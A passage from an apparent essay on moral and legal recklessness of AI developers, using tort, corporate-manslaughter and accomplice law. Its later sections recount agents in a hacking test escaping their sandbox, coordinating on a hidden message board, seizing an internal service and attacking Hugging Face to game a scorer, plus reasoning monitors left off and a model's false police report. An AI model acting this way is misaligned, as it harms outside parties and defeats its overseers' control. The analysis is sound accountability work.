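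When a developer admits to a large risk and could reduce it by stopping, his own exposure is mainly evidence that he thinks the gamble is worth taking for someone in his position. That is some reason to trust him, just as a surgeon who would have the same operation herself is easier to trust than one who wouldn't. But the gamble may not be worth taking for people whose position differs from his.

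### The same danger, a different gamble

Bostrom's formula, which compares people's life expectancy with and without superintelligence, can help to show why. Bostrom applies it to the average person, but he also points out that the best time to launch is different for the old and the young. The figures that follow are an illustration and not his own. Suppose success would give everyone 20 extra years, and that someone has *L* years left without it. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises her life expectancy if

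(1 − *x*) × (*L* + 20) > *L*,

which means that *x* has to be less than 20/(*L* + 20).

| | Years left without superintelligence | Risk below which launching raises life expectancy | Change in life expectancy at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man in his eighties | 8 | 71% | Gains 11.6 years |
| A founder in middle age | 40 | 33% | Gains 2 years |
| A girl of ten | 75 | 21% | Loses 8.5 years |

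At a 30% risk, all three are equally likely to die in the launch. The founder could sincerely take this gamble for his own sake, and the old man might thank him for it, but he would be taking an expected eight and a half years from the girl, who has more years to lose than he does and the same 20 to gain.

The difference matters less if the risk is lower or the benefits are greater. At a 10% risk, all three gain, and if success gave everyone 1,400 years, each of them would gain at any risk below about 94%. But if the treatments cost so much, or reached the girl's country so late, that she gained only five years, launching would lower her life expectancy at any risk above about 6%.

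The founder may also get things she doesn't. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory". If these made every later year of his life twice as good, and he cared about quality as well as length, his limit would rise from 33% to 67%. But Bostrom thinks the poor and the sick have the least to lose from an early launch and the most to gain. A rich and healthy founder is risking a better life than most people have, so his willingness to risk it is somewhat better evidence that he expects things to go well.

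Some people may see something attractive in the bad outcome. The best-known example is Elon Musk's remark that he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", even if AI turned out not to be good for humanity. Fortune (2025) reported that he said this at the launch of his chatbot Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and Scientific American (2025) quotes the same words. The essay from If Anyone Builds It dates the remark to June 2025.

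Musk said only that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome, which he thought less likely than a good one. He has also said that he held back from AI for years because he didn't want to "make Terminator real", but then decided that it was happening anyway and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. So he may have been expressing resignation more than enthusiasm. Still, a man who thinks the end of the world would be worth seeing has a little less to lose from it than a mother who wants her children to grow up. If curiosity helped persuade him to take part, the fact that he would die too should not reassure her.

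### Does dying with people make it fair?

A developer might accept that the gambles differ and still say the risk is fair because he asks nobody to run a danger he won't run himself. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argues that we have to put up with the risks we all impose on one another, such as those of ordinary driving, but that someone hurt by a much greater risk than she imposes in return is normally entitled to compensation. Two pilots flying near each other impose reciprocal risks, but each also imposes a nonreciprocal risk on the people in the houses below, who do nothing to endanger the pilots.

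If the plane hits a house, the pilot will probably die along with the family inside. Fletcher still counts the risk as nonreciprocal, because the danger to the pilot comes from his own flying and not from anything the family does. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. They may impose reciprocal risks on one another, so engineers at one company have little basis for complaining that another endangers them. But most people are not building superintelligence, so the risk developers impose on them is nonreciprocal even if the developers also endanger themselves.

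Fletcher's theory is about who should pay for accidents, not whether the pilot should fly. He allows that society may need some people to bear more than their share of risk, provided they can recover damages if they are hurt. He also thinks the pilot's attitude to the family is irrelevant to what the pilot owes them, so a nonreciprocal risk need not be a reckless one. But the arrangement is fair to the family because they can be compensated, and extinction would leave no one to compensate.

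Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's principle. He thinks it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. Developers do no better by this standard, because they can choose not to create the danger and the public can't escape it. The developers' own risk of dying doesn't change who can avoid the danger or how the benefits are shared.

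Altman himself once complained about not having control. *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* recalls him telling the *New Yorker* in 2016 that if he weren't "in on this", he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Developers may share the danger with everyone else, but they have control that others lack, just as a driver can brake and a passenger can't, even if both are equally likely to die in a crash.

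In some catastrophes the danger would not be equal either. In the same *New Yorker* profile, which SFist (2016) quotes, Altman lists his preparations for the end of the world: guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli gas masks and a patch of land in Big Sur he could fly to. His backup plan for a pandemic was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

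Critics sometimes make too much of Altman's preparations. The lawsuit by Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. links them to the risk of AI attacking us, but in the longer passage Altman talks first about a synthetic virus, and mentions hostile AI and nuclear war as other scenarios that people discuss. He told Business Insider at the time that there was a "tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for". In October 2023, when an interviewer asked whether he had a bunker, he said he had "structures" but wouldn't call them a bunker. According to Business Insider, he added that none of it would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI) went wrong.

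He is probably right about a superintelligence that set out to kill everyone. But gas masks and a remote ranch could be very useful if someone used AI to make a virus, or if a cyberattack cut off the food supply. Preparing for such disasters isn't wrong, and plenty of people would do it if they could afford to. But neither a developer who has somewhere to fly to nor a company that builds a refuge for its own staff can claim to share those dangers equally with a nurse in Manila. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that "we're definitely going to build a bunker" before releasing AGI, according to Fortune (2025).

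### Is equal regard enough?

Suppose a developer has no bunker, expects no special benefits and would suffer the same harm as everyone else. He may say that he gives other people's lives the same weight as his own.

In October 1961, James Atencio and James Marshall spent a Sunday drinking wine with Stewart Britch in a Boston rooming house. In the evening they played Russian roulette. Marshall spun the revolver, which held one cartridge, pointed it at his own head and pulled the trigger. Atencio did the same. Then Britch took his turn and died. The three men had shared the danger about as equally as people can, but a jury convicted both survivors of manslaughter. In *Commonwealth v. Atencio* (1963), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the convictions because of the men's "mutual encouragement in a joint enterprise". The court assumed that Britch's choice to play would have defeated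 a civil claim over his death, but it did not accept that choice as an excuse for the other two on the criminal charge.

Developers could object that the result of their work depends on skill, while the result of Russian roulette depends on chance. The judges drew a similar distinction, saying that much in a drag race depends on the driver's ability. They noted that courts in Pennsylvania and Georgia had refused to hold racers guilty of manslaughter when a competitor died. But they saw no difficulty in holding racers responsible for the death of a third person, and nearly everyone is a third person in the race to build superintelligence.

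Some drivers also ignore passengers who want them to stop. In Ohio in 2001, Joe Nguyen's two passengers teased him that his car was small and slow, so he sped up. When they shouted at him to stop, he turned up the music. He was driving at more than 100 miles an hour on a wet, dark road with a 35 mph limit when he lost control, and one of the passengers died. In *State v. Nguyen* (2003), the Ohio Court of Appeals treated his disregard of their pleas as further evidence of recklessness. The risk to his own life played no part in the court's reasoning.

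A driver may fail to see a danger even though he shares it with his passengers. In *People v Garner* (2016), decided by New York's Appellate Division, Second Department, a driver ignored a passenger's request to slow down from about 100 miles an hour, and two of his passengers died. The jury convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, which means he failed to perceive the risk. A developer who has told interviewers the odds of disaster can't say he failed to perceive it.

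Nguyen may have cared about his friends exactly as much as he cared about himself that night, but he didn't care much about either. Strawson thought we demand some degree of regard from one another, and nobody meets that demand by having equally little regard for himself. If Darla, who was very fond of Abe, had first pointed the gun at her own head, her game would have been no better a reason for pointing it at his. People may be entitled to put little value on their own lives, but that doesn't entitle them to do the same with other people's.

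Suppose two founders approve identical launches for identical reasons, each believing that the launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth. One lives in California. The other has moved to a space station with enough supplies for the rest of his life. Most people will think worse of the founder on the space station, with good reason, because he has left others to face a danger that he arranged to escape. But the founder in California has imposed the same risk on the public for the same reasons, so on Alexander and Ferzan's theory he is just as reckless.

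His exposure could even be a bad sign. The Alabama judges who sided with Essary accepted that some acts are so reckless that we may conclude the driver had no regard for his own safety either. A founder may be that sort of person if he believes in a 10% danger, could make it much smaller by waiting, and goes ahead because he wants to be first. If so, the public loses the protection that a more selfish founder's concern for his own safety would provide. A shipowner who has to sail with his passengers has a selfish reason to get the hull inspected, but that reason is weak if he doesn't much mind drowning.

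## Can a company be reckless when no one in it sees the whole risk?

The founders in these examples decide alone, knowing all the facts. Real AI companies divide the work among hundreds or thousands of people, so knowledge of the dangers is divided too.

Suppose a company plans to test how well its new model can hack. Nadia maintains the sealed test environment and knows it has a hole. Owen measures what models can do and knows this one can find and use such holes. Petra runs the monitoring and knows nobody will be watching over the weekend. The three never discuss what they know. Grace, the head of research, knows none of this and approves the test on Friday. By Sunday the model has escaped and shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient has died.

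Anyone who knew all three facts would have thought an undetected escape almost certain, but nobody thought so. Suppose Nadia saw a 5% chance that the model could use the hole and a 10% chance that the monitors would miss it, which put the overall risk at 0.5%. Owen thought there was only a 2% chance of a hole and trusted the monitors as much as Nadia did, so his figure was 0.2%. Petra agreed with Owen about the chance of a hole and with Nadia about the chance that the model could use it, so her figure was 0.1%.

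Alexander and Ferzan would judge each of them by their own estimate of the risk. An email might have shown any of them that the danger was much greater, so all three may be slightly reckless. But none of them consciously took a risk nearly as large as the company's. If the company itself was reckless, it must somehow have been aware of a danger that its staff were not.

### Finding someone senior enough

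Under the identification doctrine, English criminal courts have traditionally looked for a company's state of mind in its most senior people. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out, and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords decided that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not Tesco's "directing mind", so his carelessness did not count as the company's.

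The doctrine suits a small firm whose owner does everything, but in a large firm the people who know about a danger are often far from the top. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But at the manslaughter trial the judge refused to combine the faults of different people, and the prosecution failed because it couldn't prove enough against any one senior manager.

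Parliament has since made companies easier to convict. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, in force since April 2008, a gross failure in how senior managers organise a company's work can make it guilty of corporate manslaughter, even if no single manager is guilty. This offence is closer to negligence than to recklessness. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of fraud and other economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. The Crime and Policing Bill was introduced in 2025 to extend this rule to every offence. Grace would probably count as a senior manager, but the rule wouldn't make her company reckless, because she didn't see the risk. Counting more people as senior managers would make the company reckless only if one of them was aware of the risk.

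American federal courts look further down the company hierarchy. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, under which a company answers for what its employees do on the job. Nadia's state of mind could then count as the company's. But the company would be responsible for accepting the 0.5% risk that Nadia believed in, not the near-certainty that nobody saw.

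### Adding the pieces together

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required for these withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. The appeals court agreed, because companies divide knowledge among employees as they do work. Under this approach, Nadia's company knew about the hole, the model's abilities and the missing monitors.

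Even so, recklessness requires someone to realise that the three facts together put people in danger, and then go ahead. Red, the driver, never multiplied her chance of hitting a pedestrian by the chance of a serious injury, but she at least knew both numbers. At Nadia's company, three people each knew one number, and none of them knew there was anything to multiply it by.

The judges in the bank's case seem to have noticed the gap. The bank was guilty only if its failure to report was wilful. To establish that, they looked for an employee who had deliberately failed to file a report, or for flagrant indifference by the bank as an organisation, rather than combining what different employees knew. In 2010 another appeals court, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made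 false claims, even though reckless disregard of the truth counts as knowledge under the statute. The judges feared that companies would be liable for what they merely ought to have known.

Australia's federal Criminal Code makes much the same distinction. A prosecutor can prove that a company was negligent by aggregating the conduct of any number of its employees, but to prove recklessness must show that the company authorised or permitted the offence, for instance through its board, a senior manager or a culture that tolerated lawbreaking. This seems right. If a company's employees together knew enough to recognise a danger, that is a good reason to call the company negligent, perhaps grossly so, but it doesn't show that the company recognised the danger.

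A company can be reckless even though nobody in it sees the whole risk, if someone in charge realises that nobody is looking for it. Keeping employees apart therefore doesn't always let a company escape blame. Suppose Grace separates the teams because she would rather not hear bad news. She has noticed that there may be dangers she isn't being told about, so she is in much the same position as the courier who won't open his suitcase. Research cited by Kierans and colleagues found that the Japanese nuclear industry, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, had a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance with the rules. An executive can know that her company has this habit without knowing which facts are being overlooked.

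### Can a company believe what none of its staff believe?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can have beliefs and aims of its own. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose Nadia's company had a three-person committee that reviewed tests. Suppose also that a test is dangerous only if the environment has a hole, the model could use it, and the monitors would miss it.

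| | Is there a hole? | Could the model use it? | Would the monitors miss it? | Is the test dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Idris | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Joan | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose everyone on a company's committee thinks a test is safe, but a majority accepts each of three claims that together imply it is dangerous. To avoid contradicting itself, the committee might agree to vote only on the three claims and accept whatever follows from them. It would then conclude that the test is dangerous, although no member believes this. If the company treated the committee's conclusion as its own view and ran the test anyway, it would be natural to say that the company had consciously disregarded the risk.

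List and Pettit think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence, and controls which one it takes. Most large companies would qualify. They also worry that if we blamed only individuals, people could organise themselves so that they did great harm together and nobody was held responsible.

However, the company in the original example had no committee and never formed a view about whether the test was dangerous. On List and Pettit's account, it was capable of seeing the danger and didn't, which again sounds like negligence. Under their theory, recklessness is easiest to establish when a company has good procedures and overrides them. That seems to favour companies without a safety committee, much as the English test in *R v G* seems to favour defendants who close their minds to risk. The remedy is to ask why the company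 had no committee. If the directors rejected one because it might slow things down, they made a choice about other people's safety even though they didn't know about the hole.

### Reading a company's mind from its systems

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant thinks it is often a mistake to search for a guilty individual. On her theory of "systems intentionality", a company reveals its state of mind through the systems, policies and practices it adopts. If a bank's software charges fees to dead customers year after year, a court shouldn't have to find an employee who intended to take their money. The American scholar Mihailis Diamantis makes a related proposal in *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), which would let jurors infer a company's state of mind from its conduct and the circumstances, as they do with a person.

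Suppose Nadia's company required three signatures to delay a test but only one to start it, and none of its forms included a question about whether anyone would be watching. That would suggest that the company cared more about speed than about people outside it, whatever Grace felt about them. This approach should appeal to quality-of-will theorists. If Sarch is right that an act can show how little weight a person gave to others' interests, a company's procedures can presumably show how much weight it gives them.

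Companies often end up with bad procedures innocently. A company may have written its forms when no model could have escaped from anything, and nobody thought to update them. After a disaster, it is easy to mistake that kind of omission for a decision. Keeping a procedure after a warning is much better evidence of disregard, because by then somebody had a reason to reconsider it. But if everyone who received the warning misunderstood it, the company may still have been negligent rather than reckless.

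### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 resembles the invented case in some ways. The company was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It had designed the environment to keep the AI agents off the internet and, in these tests, apart from each other. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face.

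OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with tasks that turned out to be impossible, and had looked for a way to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, and seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get those answers past it. But the scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

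The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They didn't examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so their findings show what the agents did but not what the staff knew.

This account comes mostly from OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity. OpenAI's longer technical report says the on-call staff traced this to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. It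 says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered.

Four days later the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. It connected the attack to its agents on 20 July.

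If this account is right, the on-call staff were probably too junior to represent OpenAI under the English doctrine, and the leaders who might have represented it had not heard the most worrying facts. Under *Bank of New England*, by contrast, OpenAI knew before it restarted the tests that its agents were passing messages, had reached the internet and had taken over an internal service. List and Pettit would look at what OpenAI had officially concluded by 7 July, which seems to be that the repairs were enough. A company that sincerely reaches a mistaken conclusion is not disregarding the danger, unless it reached that conclusion recklessly.

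OpenAI's systems look worse. The company already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. It says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that stop a model from hacking, since it wanted to know how well the model could hack. But it could have monitored the model's reasoning without affecting its score, so this doesn't explain why nobody did. The gap suggests negligence if staff never thought to extend the monitoring to these tests, but it begins to look like recklessness if someone proposed doing so and a manager refused to save time or computing power.

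### What California alleges

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, makes allegations that could each describe recklessness or negligence, depending on what people at OpenAI believed. The Attorney General alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" of escape, tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

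| Allegation | Negligent if | Reckless if |
|---|---|---|
| Staff missed signs that agents had escaped | They should have understood the signs but didn't | They suspected an escape and avoided finding out |
| Staff ignored the signs | They unreasonably thought the activity was harmless | They realised that outsiders might be harmed and let the test continue without a good reason |
| OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment | Leaders unreasonably believed that the environment would hold | Leaders realised that it might not hold and went ahead without adequate precautions |
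| OpenAI lost control more than 80 times | Nobody connected the incidents, though someone should have | Leaders saw the pattern and kept testing in much the same way |

The decisions to let the test continue on 27 June and to resume on 7 July matter most, because both times people had seen something wrong and had to choose what to do about it. Their messages from the time would help to show what they thought might happen. If an on-call engineer wrote that the agents were only disturbing other experiments, she was at most careless about outsiders. If she wrote that the agents might attack another company, and a manager told her to let them finish, the manager would have a great deal to explain. For 7 July, it would matter whether anyone asked if the agents might find another way out, and what answer they got.

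It also matters when managers learned of the 80 incidents. If they knew about some before July, that would suggest they saw the attack coming. Incidents discovered only afterwards can't show that, but they affect how we should judge any test OpenAI has run since.

Investigators may find this evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. California's Attorney General complains that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted summaries. Such responses are weak evidence of guilt, because a company may have legitimate reasons to resist a subpoena, but they leave outsiders relying on OpenAI's own account.

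OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the shorter account it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The second wording comes close to admitting negligence, but OpenAI doesn't admit in either account that anyone saw the danger and accepted it.

The Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but what people could have foreseen mostly bears on negligence, while recklessness depends on what they did foresee. The claim may also be too strong. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators describes expecting something much simpler than hundreds of separate agents forming teams. OpenAI's staff may not have expected this either, but they didn't need to predict it to realise that an agent which had already reached the internet without permission might do so again.

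OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson also said that the company took misalignment seriously and had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI is not alone. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing. In their suit against five developers, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. cite a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. None of this shows that OpenAI took enough care, though it may be a good reason for California to sue other companies too. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats didn't have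 one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo put at risk by not having one. The reply may even hurt OpenAI on the question of recklessness, because a company that had identified the challenge can hardly have been unaware of it.

OpenAI deserves more credit for the improvements it has made since July. It has written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. California's rules of evidence generally forbid using such repairs to prove earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them. It would also be unfair to treat them as a confession in a moral argument. But if managers learn that people are ignoring the new rules, it will be much harder to blame the next attack on a gap that nobody had noticed.

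California could win its case against OpenAI without showing that anyone there consciously took an unjustified risk, so the court may never have to decide whether the company was reckless. The Attorney General has sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for a crime of recklessness. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. A business can break California's unfair competition law without meaning to or realising it. Nuisance may depend more on what the company knew. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had actually known of the hazard, but let the trial judge infer this from circumstantial evidence.

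### Who inside the company is to blame?

Blaming a company doesn't reduce the blame its members deserve. If two men murder someone by pushing a car off a cliff with the victim inside, each is guilty of the whole murder. Nadia, Owen, Petra and Grace may each be to blame, in different degrees, whether or not their company is.

An engineer's share of the blame depends on what she knew and what she could have done. Nadia couldn't cancel the test, but she could have repaired the hole or told Grace about it. If she had told Grace how dangerous it was, and Grace had gone ahead anyway, Grace would have been the reckless one. Nadia would still bear some blame if she then helped start the test, knowing that nobody had fixed the hole. Engineers can reasonably leave many decisions to their managers, but not after learning that the managers are ignoring the danger.

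Executives can affect risk in ways that engineers usually can't, because they decide how fast the company moves, what it spends on monitoring and which teams talk to each other. Petra's empty weekend shift affected one test, whereas Grace would have affected every test for a year if she had cut the monitoring budget. She would be reckless if she had no good reason for the cut and realised that some of those tests might go badly wrong, even if she couldn't have said which ones.

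Directors are further from the tests but have more power, since they can replace the chief executive. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court considered an ice-cream company whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety, and nothing in its minutes suggested that the reports had reached it. The court let a shareholder's suit against the directors go ahead, because directors have to make a good-faith effort to oversee the risks most central to the business. Directors of an AI company who never ask about escaped agents can't excuse themselves by saying nobody told them. Directors who have never thought about the danger may be only negligent, but few directors of a leading AI company could still say they haven't thought about it.

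Dissent can change the dissenter's share of responsibility, and other people's too. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning because cold might stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. The engineers had done much of what we could ask of them, and after their warning the managers could not say they hadn't known about the danger. Dissent counts for less if the dissenter complains only to friends, or files an objection to protect herself and then works as hard as before on what she objects to.

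Resigning doesn't undo the work a person has already done. If Owen had spent three years making the model better at hacking, the model would be just as dangerous on the day he left. The Model Penal Code similarly requires accomplices who change their minds to do more than walk away. They must also undo the effect of their help, warn the police in time or make a proper effort to prevent the crime. By this standard, an employee who resigns and warns the public, as Jacob Coxon did, has done more than one who leaves quietly for a better-paid job, though neither has necessarily made up for the earlier work, if that work was wrong.

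Staying may sometimes be better than resigning. Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. A safety researcher at an AI company may think, plausibly, that her replacement would find fewer problems or keep quiet about them. But this argument can justify staying whatever the company does, and anyone with a large salary and unvested shares has a financial reason to accept it. She can test it by deciding in advance which warnings the company must act on, and by when, for her to stay. If the company misses those deadlines and she finds new reasons to stay, she should suspect that she is no longer staying to make it safer.
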